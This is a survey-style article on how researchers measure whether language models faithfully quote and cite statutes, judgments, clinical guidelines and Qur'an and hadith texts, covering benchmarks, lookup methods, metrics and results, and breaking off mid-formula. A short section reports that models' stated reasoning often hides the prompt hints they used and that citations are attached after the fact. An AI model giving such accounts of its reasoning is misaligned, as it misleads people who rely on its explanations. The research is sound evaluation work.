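# Measuring how faithfully language models report authoritative texts in medicine, law, religion and elections

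## What it means for an answer to be faithful to a source

In language model research, faithfulness is the degree to which a source supports what an answer states, quotes or attributes to it. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text. People now ask these programs questions they used to take to a lawyer, a pharmacist, an imam or an election office, such as what a court held, what dose a guideline recommends, whether a saying of the Prophet Muhammad is authentic, or when a voter must register. Unlike most questions, these are settled by an authoritative source, which is a text that a community or institution treats as deciding what people may assert. Authoritative sources include statutes, judgments, clinical guidelines, scriptures and official election notices.

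Anyone can in principle compare an answer with its source text, but researchers do this in many ways and share little vocabulary. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on systems that generate text with evidence attached, and counted 300 different metrics. Only two of the 19 evaluation frameworks they found appeared in more than one study.

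### Why wording, attribution and date matter

An answer could copy a statute perfectly and still mislead a defendant if it left out the judgment that fixes what the statute means. The reading of a single conjunction can make a difference of years in prison. Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced a mandatory minimum of 15 years. He asked for relief under the "safety valve", a federal provision that lets judges go below the minimum for some defendants. The provision lists three kinds of criminal history, with "and" before the last. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether any one of the three rules a defendant out, or only all three together. The justices held by six to three that any one is enough, according to the Supreme Court Case Tracker's summary. Law360's *Context Is Everything In Justices' Sentencing Relief Decision*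 quotes Justice Elena Kagan's statement, written for the majority, that the word "cannot be construed in the abstract".

The verbs in clinical guidelines indicate how strong the advice is. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. An answer that swaps the two still reads well, but it changes the strength of the advice.

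With scripture, attribution matters as much as wording. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Ansari*, describe an Islamic assistant that searches authenticated texts before it answers. They point out that a paraphrase of a hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds) is a substantive error if it omits the chain of people who transmitted the report, even when the gist is right. They add that a model that invents a hadith manufactures religious authority. As an example of a real failure, they report that as late as mid-2025 ChatGPT told users that washing the knees was a preferred step of ritual ablution, a practice found in no Qur'anic verse, hadith or school of Islamic law.

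An answer about the law must also be faithful to the version that applies to the case. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai Supreme Court case in which an insured woman's sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. Parliament added siblings in 2015, so a model that relies on today's text will cite the right section but give the wrong answer. Of 156,650 Thai court decisions, 50.7% cite law that has since changed. *NitiBench+* also tested 13 models by giving them the correct section in either its old or its current version and grading their answers on a ten-point bar examination rubric. Scores were 0.45 points lower with the current text where the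 amendment had changed the rule, but no lower where it had changed only the wording. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the paper examines grades whether a model uses the right version of the law.

In law, the right text is sometimes an older version. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that, under the principle of non-retroactivity, the applicable version is generally the one in force when the relevant events occurred, though there are exceptions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) therefore tests for two opposite mistakes on 312 questions of German statute law: applying a rule after the legislature has replaced it, and applying a newer rule when the older one governs the facts. Medicine is simpler in this respect because patients normally need current advice. Yet *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers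 had changed over the years, and the models scored higher when graded against the outdated answers than against the current ones.

### Faithful and correct are different things

A statement is correct if it is true, whatever any source contains, so an answer can be correct without being faithful. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) give the example of the claim that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage in *Hallucination-Free?*, an audit of commercial legal research tools. They call the claim grounded if the citation is to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on that right, and ungrounded if there is no citation. If the citation is to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, they call the claim "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination, even though it is true.

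An answer can also be faithful to its source and still be wrong. One of the tools, Lexis+ AI, gave the "undue burden" test as the standard for abortion restrictions and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes the test and that no court had overturned. But the test comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, 2023) provides the most widely used standard for support. A source supports a statement if an ordinary reader of the source would agree with the sentence "According to the source, this is so". The statement must make sense on its own and is read as of a given time. For example, "It is 10 mg" has to become "the daily dose of this drug for adults is 10 mg" before anyone can judge it. Each such checkable statement is a claim,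 and a long answer may contain dozens. The standard does not test whether a claim is true, so a repealed statute still supports a claim that repeats its rule, even though the rule is no longer law.

Some researchers do not separate faithfulness from correctness. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as alignment with "the ground truth or source material". If a guideline is out of date, an exact summary of it matches the source but not the truth, and this definition doesn't settle whether the summary is faithful. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it adheres to the documents the system was given. Magesh and colleagues also require those documents to be governing law, because a lawyer can't use a faithful account of law from the wrong jurisdiction. Both definitions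 of grounded are defensible, but they produce different error rates from the same answers. Scoring faithfulness and correctness separately avoids this problem. Schreieder and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which is to always measure correctness and to measure support or citation quality alongside it.

### Three questions, and seven ways to fail them

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026), a conceptual paper on health information, divides citation checking into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation, given its date, the population it covers and its issuer's authority. This order is practical because a program can often answer the first question with a search, while the second requires reading the source and the third requires knowledge of the patient, case or election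 that the source may not contain.

An example in which the medical bodies, drug and disease are all invented makes the possible errors easier to see. Suppose that recommendation 4.2 of the Norland Medical Board's 2026 guideline reads: "Offer ostrivane 10 mg once daily to adults under 75 with Marlow's disease, unless they are pregnant. Consider 5 mg once daily for adults aged 75 or over." In the Board's 2019 edition, the dose for adults under 75 was 20 mg. A second body, the Westmark Medical Society, has published nothing about the drug.

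| Kind of error | Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | "The Norland Board's 2026 guideline on ostrivane for children sets the dose at 2 mg." | The Board has no guideline for children. |
| Wrong attribution | "The Westmark Society advises offering ostrivane 10 mg once daily to adults under 75 with Marlow's disease, unless they are pregnant." | The advice is Norland's. |
| Wrong location | "In recommendation 7.1, Norland advises offering ostrivane 10 mg once daily to adults under 75 with Marlow's disease, unless they are pregnant." | The advice is in 4.2. |
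| Altered quotation | "Norland's words are: 'Consider ostrivane 10 mg once daily for adults under 75 with Marlow's disease, unless they are pregnant.'" | The original verb is "offer". |
| Misrepresented content | "Norland advises against ostrivane from the age of 75." | Norland allows 5 mg at that age. |
| Omitted condition | "Norland advises offering ostrivane 10 mg once daily to adults under 75 with Marlow's disease." | The exception for pregnancy is missing. |
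| Superseded text | "Norland advises offering ostrivane 20 mg once daily to adults under 75 with Marlow's disease, unless they are pregnant." | This was the advice in 2019. |

These kinds of error overlap (the altered quotation also misstates the strength of the advice), and researchers who plant errors in legal texts to test checkers use their own taxonomy. The errors also differ considerably in how much harm they do. A wrong paragraph number wastes a reader's time, while the missing exception could harm a pregnant patient. A catalogue search exposes the guideline that does not exist, and a test for verbatim match, which checks that a quotation reproduces the source's wording, exposes the changed verb. Neither test detects the missing exception, because everything that remains in that answer comes from the guideline.

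For this reason, support is graded as full, partial, none or contradiction. The answer without the exception has partial support, and the guideline contradicts the answer about patients over 75. Partial support is the hardest grade to detect automatically. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) compared automatic scores with human judgments of full, partial and no support, and found that no metric did consistently well.

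Superseded text poses a different problem, because an answer based on it may be perfectly faithful to a real document. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, isolate this problem using internet technical standards, which replace one another on recorded dates. They ask which document specifies a given topic as of a certain date, then change the date while keeping the answer fixed. The same answer is right for dates before the replacement and wrong for dates after it.

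### How researchers put the question to a model

In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory. In a source-supplied test, the researcher places the text in the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation falls between the two, with a system first searching a collection for relevant passages and then answering from them. *NitiBench+* tests all three conditions. Models answer Thai legal questions from memory, then with the sections the court relied on, then with a search tool over the law in force on the day.

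Comparing the settings helps to locate the cause of a failure. A model that fails closed-book may not remember the text, while one that fails with the right passage in its prompt has misread or misapplied it. Even strong models do this. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old clinical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0% of cases but carried all of it into the new recommendation in only 77.9%. In the smaller model they studied most closely, common faults included dropped qualifiers, wrong strength and wrong population, much like those in the invented answers above.

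Graders traditionally compare the output with a reference answer, which is a correct answer that an expert has written or approved. Malin and colleagues note that open questions need a reference answer, whereas a checker can compare a summary with the text it summarises. Reference answers are scarce because qualified people have little time to write them, so machines do much of the grading. An entailment model is trained to predict whether one text follows from another. Given a guideline passage and a claim, it returns a score for how well the passage supports the claim. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade another model's output.

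These graders differ in how well they work on different kinds of text. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) measured how often a scorer ranks a supported sentence above an unsupported one, where 0.5 is chance. One entailment model scored 0.90 on a set of short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers. Other entailment models did better on the long answers, so the problem was with that model rather than the whole method. An LLM judge did not show the same drop, but it cost roughly a hundred times as much and its verdicts can vary from run to run.

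Researchers judge a checker by counting its hits and false alarms. If 20 of 100 citations are wrong and the checker flags 24, including 16 of the wrong ones, it has 16 hits and 8 false alarms.

| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of real errors that the checker flags | 16 of 20 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | share of sound items that it leaves alone | 72 of 80 = 0.90 |
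| Precision | share of its flags that are right | 16 of 24 = 0.67 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | (0.80 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.85 |

Balanced accuracy keeps a checker from scoring well just because most citations are sound. If 20 of 100 citations contain errors, a checker that flags nothing is correct on the other 80, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. Precision falls as errors become rarer. On 1,000 citations with 20 errors, a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound citations should catch 16 errors but also flag 98 sound citations, for a precision of 0.14.

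Precision, recall and F1 can also describe a model's citations. If a court relied on four sections and the model cites three, two of them correctly, its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.50 and its F1 0.57. These scores can miss errors that don't change which sections are cited. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues replaced the law in force at the time with the current text, the quality of the answers fell, but citation F1 did not reflect this because the section numbers were still right.

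### The other meaning of "faithful"

Researchers also use "faithful" to describe the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, if it shows how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, that a faithful interpretation accurately represents the process behind a prediction. Stated reasoning is often unfaithful in this sense. According to work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models frequently answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning.

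A citation can also be correct without being faithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document influenced the answer. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then attaches a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this way.

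A pharmacist checking a dose against a guideline doesn't need to know whether the model used the guideline to produce its answer, because the pharmacist can see whether the dose is there. How the model produced its answer matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system next year. If the model has been answering from memory, its answer may not change when the guideline does.

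## Looking up quotations and citations in a fixed body of texts

The most direct way to measure faithfulness is to search a fixed collection of texts for the words or reference that a model attributes to a source. The collection serves as the standard, so nobody has to write a correct answer to the original question first. Scripture suits this method because its wording is fixed, and case law suits it because a citation gives the volume and page where the named case should begin.

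### The five steps of a lookup

1. The checker finds the span, which is the stretch of the answer that purports to quote or cite something.
2. It normalises the span by removing differences that don't matter, such as punctuation and extra spaces.
3. It searches the collection for an exact match.
4. If there is none, it searches for an approximate match and measures how close the two texts are.
5. It labels the span as correct or incorrect, and some checkers also supply the genuine text.

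Much of what researchers know about these steps comes from a competition on quotations from the Qur'an and hadith, which Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) describe in *IslamicEval 2025*. Finding the span takes some care because models introduce scripture in many ways and don't always mark where it ends. In *TCE at IslamicEval 2025*, ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to look for phrases that usually introduce a verse or hadith. They then used approximate matching to find the extracted words in the original answer, in case the model had altered them while copying. In *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025) let their model run Python code to find where each span began and ended, since language models are bad at counting characters.

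Al Adel and colleagues built a search that runs in stages and stops at the first confident match. It starts with the exact text, then tries the normalised text, then looks for shared runs of three characters. If those fail, it compares meanings using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), then counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Clean quotations are checked almost instantly, and only damaged ones reach the slower stages.

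A common measure of closeness is the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words or characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. One simple score divides its length by the length of the longer text. For example, the invented Norland guideline contains the 11-word sentence "Consider 5 mg once daily for adults aged 75 or over". If a model quotes it with "Offer" in place of "Consider", ten words still match in order and the score is 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91. A checker with a threshold of 0.90 would pass this quotation, although the new verb turns weak advice into strong advice. The same checker would reject the accurate partial quotation "5 mg once daily", which scores 4 ÷ 11 = 0.36.

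### Rules that change the score

Arabic marks short vowels with diacritics, small signs above or below the letters. Everyday text usually omits them, but in the Qur'an they can decide the meaning. Verse 9:3 means that God disowns the idolaters, and so does His Messenger. Changing one vowel at the end of "His Messenger" makes it mean that God disowns both the idolaters and the Messenger. Under the IslamicEval guidelines, a wrong diacritic counts as an error but a missing one does not. A checker that strips diacritics during normalisation can't apply this rule because it can no longer detect the wrong ones. ElKoumy and colleagues tested the effect of removing diacritics on the competition's development data, the labelled examples that teams used to tune their systems. Without diacritics, the share of quotations judged correctly fell from 90% to 87% for GPT-4o and from 73.7% to 70.9% for the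 smaller model Gemma-12B.

Partial quotations need a rule too. Qur'an 4:43 tells believers not to approach prayer while intoxicated. A quotation that stops after "do not approach prayer" matches the text word for word but reverses its meaning. Under the IslamicEval guidelines, any incomplete verse or hadith is an error. The system described in *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025), built at the Saudi company HUMAIN, was more lenient with hadiths. It accepted any unbroken span of a genuine hadith, on the grounds that people often quote hadiths in part. Annotators had labelled 97% of the hadiths it accepted in the development data as correct. Either few of the quotations were partial, or the annotators didn't enforce the completeness rule strictly.

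All the texts in IslamicEval were Arabic, which avoids the problem of translation. Marmaduke Pickthall's English version of Qur'an 1:2 is "Praise be to Allah, Lord of the Worlds", while Abdullah Yusuf Ali's is "Praise be to Allah, the Cherisher and Sustainer of the worlds". They share seven words in order, so the score is 7 ÷ 11 = 0.64, and a checker that contained only one version would reject the other. For translated scripture, a researcher has to either load every accepted translation into the collection or judge meaning instead of wording, which is no longer a lookup. Mubarak and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people pass on hadiths in languages such as Turkish, Farsi, Malay and Urdu, and expect models built for those languages to make different mistakes.

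Loosening the threshold for an approximate match lets a system accept more correct quotations, but also more incorrect ones. On the development data, Omayrah and colleagues tried three rules for accepting a Qur'anic verse. Precision is the share of accepted verses that were correct, and recall is the share of correct verses that the system accepted.

| Rule for accepting a verse | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
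|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match within a genuine text | 88% | 95% | 85% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| Similarity of at least 0.65 | 88% | 86% | 97% |

Exact matching rejected 15% of the correct verses, which Omayrah and colleagues attribute to the Qur'an's several valid spellings. The loosest rule accepted nearly all the correct verses but also more of the altered ones. For hadiths, approximate matching accepted fewer correct quotations than exact matching (54% against 76%), and lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.25 changed nothing. Looser matching should accept more quotations, so something else in the system probably determined those results.

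### How often six models quoted scripture correctly

To create the data for IslamicEval 2025, Mubarak and colleagues gave six models 251 questions about Islam, with an Arabic prompt asking for evidence from the Qur'an and hadith, and collected 1,506 question-and-answer pairs. Specialists in Islamic studies marked by hand every span presented as a verse or hadith. They checked verses against the standard text and hadiths against the six most authoritative collections, and labelled a span incorrect if it contained any mistake. When they could identify the intended verse or hadith, they added the correct text.

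| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.01% | 467 | 63.17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% |

The results vary widely across the six models. Llama offered 564 hadiths, more than two per answer, and three were correct. The two lowest-scoring models are the general multilingual ones. Of the others, ALLaM and Jais focus on Arabic, and the Gemma versions came from the team behind Fanar, an Arabic AI platform. All six models are small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

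Every model did worse on hadiths than on verses. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the hadith collections being much larger and more varied than the Qur'an, which is short and standardised. Retrieval helped the Gemma model considerably with both. It also made the answers almost five times as long, with three times as many verses, so the model produced more incorrect verses in total with retrieval than without it (about 294 against 190), even though a larger share of its verses were correct.

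Only one annotator labelled each answer, so some labels are probably wrong. The annotators didn't check chapter numbers or hadith references, so a perfectly quoted verse with the wrong chapter number counted as correct. They also didn't check whether the answer was right or whether the quotation was relevant to the question.

### Finding, validating and correcting quotations

The competition then tested whether software could reproduce the specialists' work. Teams had to find the spans, label each as correct or incorrect, and correct the wrong ones, with a test set of 104 answers for each task. The organisers scored the first task by classing every character as part of a verse, part of a hadith or neither, and averaging the F1 scores of the three classes so that long stretches of ordinary text wouldn't dominate the result. They scored the other two tasks by plain accuracy.

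| Team | Finding (F1) | Validating (accuracy) | Correcting (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BurhanAI | 90.06% | 88.60% | 66.56% |
| HUMAIN | 87.20% | 86.14% | 68.18% |
| TCE | 86.11% | 89.82% | not entered |
| Isnad AI | 66.97% | not entered | not entered |
| mucAI | 44.88% | not entered | not entered |
| Baseline | 36.17% | 70.00% | 67.52% |

Each baseline is the score of a trivial program that finds no quotations, labels every quotation correct, or labels every error uncorrectable. Compared with these baselines, the leading teams did well at finding quotations. Isnad AI, which trained its system on verses and hadiths inserted into stock phrases, scored far below the teams that used large language models. Larger models weren't always better. BurhanAI's best result came from o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and GPT-5 wasn't among the team's top three.

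Validation accuracy was also well above its baseline, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong quotations and rejecting correct ones. On the development data, TCE's checker accepted 98.6% of the correct quotations, but 13% of the quotations it accepted were wrong. Together with the overall accuracy, those figures imply that it accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the wrong quotations. Accepting a wrong quotation is the more serious mistake for a tool meant to protect readers from false scripture. All the teams had to label every span, whereas Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, let a checker abstain when several models disagree.

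Researchers have since turned the validation data into a test for models themselves. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version in which a model decides both whether a sentence is a verse or a hadith and whether it is correct. The 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 scored 81.38%, close to the strongest multilingual models. This score isn't comparable with the teams' scores because the multiple-choice version has four possible labels instead of two.

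The systems failed at correcting wrong quotations. HUMAIN's winning score of 68.18% was barely above the 67.52% a system would get by declaring every error uncorrectable. The published percentages fit a test set of 308 wrong quotations, which would put HUMAIN two quotations ahead of this baseline. The baseline is high because about two-thirds of the wrong quotations had no genuine text to restore. Correction therefore combines two tasks, restoring damaged quotations and recognising invented ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how well a system does each. HUMAIN's system restored some quotations, but if it restored *k* correctly and finished two ahead, it must also have supplied a genuine text for *k* − 2 quotations that had none. Separate scores for the two tasks would have shown this directly.

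The results from HUMAIN's system fit this reading. Approximate matching alone scored 57.48%, adding exact matching raised the score to 65.91%, and adding a model that re-ranked candidates by meaning raised it to 68.18%. Omayrah and colleagues report that some invented passages share only a word or two with any authentic text, and that offering no correction might then be better than offering a doubtful one. BurhanAI also gave GPT-5 the full texts and tools to search them, but this approach scored 61.04%, below the baseline. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that preventing false quotations while the model is writing, for example through retrieval, makes more sense than repairing them afterwards.

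### Attribution in the 2026 edition, and a stricter test of memory

The second edition of the competition fills some of the gaps in the first. According to IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, the organisers now divide citations into verses, the text of a hadith (the *matn*), its chain of narrators (the *isnad*) and the claimed source, such as a chapter of the Qur'an or a named collection. Finding these fragments is still scored character by character, but the scoring rules for *subtask 1* now have five classes, one for each kind of fragment and one for everything else. Magdy (2026), in *Call for Participation*, also announced a new task on whether a citation is relevant to the question, and a limit of 13 billion parameters on teams' models. Teams had until 1 August 2026 to submit.

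Under the rules for *subtask 2*, the validation task, a chain of narrators or claimed source is scored only if the quoted text is correct. In the organisers' example, a model alters the words of a verse and attributes it to verse 38 of the chapter al-Zumar. The verse is incorrect, so the attribution is not scored. This avoids penalising one mistake twice, and it is hard to say what the right source of a non-existent text would be. But it also means that an invented hadith attributed to a respected collection counts only as a wrong text and not as a false attribution, even though the collection's name gives it authority.

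IslamicEval let models choose which verses to quote, and a model may well choose the ones it reproduces best. *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content* (Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues, International Islamic University Malaysia, 2026) tested how often models could generate Qur'anic verses that matched the genuine text exactly. Most small open models did so less than 1% of the time, and the best commercial models reached 69%. Giving smaller models a tool for fetching verses from a database raised their accuracy above 95%. The Qur'an has a little over 6,000 verses and fits easily into a database, so applications have no good reason to rely on a model's memory of it.

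### Looking up legal citations

Legal citations are easier to look up than quotations because they have a rigid form. The citation "466 U.S. 668" means page 668 of volume 466 of the *United States Reports*, where *Strickland v. Washington* begins. The simplest test is whether a case begins on the cited page and has the name the model gave it.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, applied this test to eight generations of ChatGPT. The Princeton researchers wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations, and gave the same prompts to each model that had been the free default between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked the resulting 8,000-plus case citations in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions, and Westlaw, a commercial database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it led to no real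 case or to a case with another name. One answer cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", for instance, but the case at that address is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). A shift to more obscure cases, which are harder to remember, may have contributed to the rise but can't explain it alone. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmarks, with a median of more than 500 later citations per case, while the GPT-4o models, which fabricated the least, cited the least well-known cases, with a median as low as 105. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so a lawyer would have more to check even if the error rate had stayed the same.

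A citation can pass this test and still be useless for the question at hand. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) sets a much harder test, in which a model has to recall from memory the authorities that a court relied on. It contains about 24,000 test items of five kinds, drawn from 1,000 US opinions. In the two hardest kinds, the model sees a legal question based on the case and has to produce the court's citations, either all of them or those missing from a partial list. None of the 21 models tested scored above 7 out of 100 on either task. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 6.80 on the full list and 6.35 on the partial one.

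A real and relevant case counts as a miss if the court didn't cite it, so these scores don't mean that 93% of the citations were fabricated. A competent lawyer answering the same question wouldn't reproduce the court's list either. Chen and colleagues say clearly that they measure recovery of one court's authorities, not the quality of legal research. Their matching rule counts a citation as correct if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so "466 U.S. 668" matches the full citation with the case name. Applied literally, the rule would also accept "466 U.S. 66", which is a different page.

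Chen and colleagues also measured what models do when they fail. Their misleading answer rate takes all the answers that score 40 or less out of 100 and gives the share that name a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty:

misleading answer rate = low-scoring answers that name an authority ÷ all low-scoring answers

The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, and 89.24% for GPT-5-mini. This is partly because the prompt told the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant citations directly. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues told three open models not to guess if they were unsure. The rate fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. The models' citations were no more accurate than before.

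Models did much better at checking citations than at producing them. Scores for checking whether a cited case was the right one ranged from 67 to 96. These scores are hard to interpret, because a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.81 while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.37. The DeepSeek model scored 0.06 on recovering citations, so greater knowledge of case law is unlikely to explain its higher score on checking them.

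### When the cited article exists but is the wrong one

Because statutes have few articles, a wrong citation will usually point to one that exists. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has 99 articles, with Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43. A program that checked only whether an article number existed would miss most mistakes, so Alrajeh compiled an index of what each Saudi article covers. The index is a simple reference answer that, once written, can be used for any question about which article governs a topic.

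The benchmark has 60 questions on each law, all in both Arabic and English. In 24, the model has to name the article that governs a topic. Another 18 ask whether a given article covers a given topic, and half of these contain a false premise. The remaining 18 are traps with no correct article. Some traps ask which article of the Saudi law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline is in the implementing regulations. One asks about Article 32, which a later decree repealed. Models never had to guess, because the prompt always let them answer that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

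Three freely available models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, named the right GDPR article 94% to 100% of the time. For the Saudi law, they named the right article only about 7% to 40% of the time and fabricated 60% to 77% of their answers. Asking in English instead of Arabic made no consistent difference. Alrajeh concludes that the models did poorly on the Saudi law because their training data contained so little of it. The language comparison supports this well, because each pair of questions has the same legal content.

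On the trap questions, the models correctly abstained 89.3% of the time for the GDPR and 50.0% for the Saudi law. The questions about deadlines in the regulations misled them in six of nine responses, and the question about the repealed article in two of four. These counts are too small to support a rate, but they show that the mistakes happen. Because of limits on free usage, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses, 55 of them from Gemini. The gap between the two laws is still clear in this smaller sample, and for each model the confidence intervals for overall accuracy on the two laws don't overlap.

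The wrong citations were hard to spot. When a Saudi article existed for the topic, 40% of the wrong answers cited an article within three of the right one. The models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of their fabrications, so a filter based on confidence would have let most of them through. Alrajeh proposes that software look up every cited article in the official text before displaying it. Since the cited article usually exists, this would help only if the software or the reader then compared the article's subject with the claim.

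### References in medicine

A reference to a medical journal article has more parts to compare than a legal citation. It includes author names, a title, a journal, a year and often a DOI, which is a permanent identifier for one publication. A checker can look up the DOI, or search for the title in an index such as PubMed, and then compare the other details with the record. A working DOI is not enough to confirm the reference, because it may lead to an unrelated article, just as 995 F.2d 348 led to an unrelated case.

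A search can fail even when the reference is real. PubMed mainly indexes journal articles, so it may have no record of a guideline that a medical society published only on its own website. The researcher has to decide whether to count such a reference as fabricated, search elsewhere or set it aside, and each choice gives a different error rate. The researcher also has to decide how to count a citation that gives the wrong year or page number for a real article. A strict rule counts it as fabricated, although a reader could still find the article.

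### Where lookup stops

Lookup takes little effort and is repeatable and easy to audit, but it can't detect when a real source is cited for something it doesn't say. A citation to *Miranda v. Arizona* for a right to same-sex marriage would pass, because the case exists and is named correctly. For this reason, Liu and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as a lower bound. Similarly, IslamicEval 2025 would have counted a perfectly quoted verse as correct even if the model then drew a ruling from it that no school of Islamic law accepts.

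Closed-book scores also don't measure how well tools that search perform. Chen and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that legal systems with retrieval can't succeed, and Alghifari and colleagues' database tool shows how much difference a search can make. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* also found that retrieval made answers to Islamic questions more accurate, with the largest gains when the model could search repeatedly and revise its answer. But models can still misquote a text they have access to. With retrieval, the Gemma model in IslamicEval got 18% of its verses and 37% of its hadiths wrong.

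## Checking each claim against the source it cites

A lookup can confirm that *Miranda v. Arizona* exists, but someone has to read the judgment to find that it doesn't support a claim about marriage. Claim-by-claim scoring uses a model for this reading. A program splits an answer into claims and pairs each claim with the passage it cites, then an entailment model or an LLM judge grades how well the passage supports the claim. Because the cited passage is the standard, the method needs no reference answer.

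### Splitting, pairing and grading

A program can split an answer into sentences by rule, but one sentence may contain several facts, and a source may support only some of them. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, had GPT-4 break medical answers into smaller claims. GPT-4 made two claims, one about men and one about women, from a sentence that gave the rate of iron-overload disease among people with a certain genetic variant as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. A doctor checked 330 of these claims and found all of them in the original answers, along with six that GPT-4 had missed.

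The program then has to match each claim to its sources. Some models put a citation after each sentence, while others list their links at the end of a paragraph. Wu and colleagues found it hard to determine which source was meant for which claim, so they checked every claim against every source in the answer. They counted a claim as supported if at least one source supported it.

Checking each claim against its cited source catches errors that would be missed by only confirming that the source exists. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) gives two examples from GPT-4 with web search. The model wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the source it cited concluded the opposite. It also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, citing a source that covered only biphasic defibrillators, a newer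 type that uses lower currents.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned such grades into two scores for their benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall is the share of claims that the cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. ALCE treats each sentence as a claim, and each citation points to a 100-word passage.

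Let *s* be a claim and *C* the set of passages it cites. Let φ(passages, *s*) be 1 if the entailment model classifies the passages as entailing the claim, and 0 otherwise.

- The recall of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
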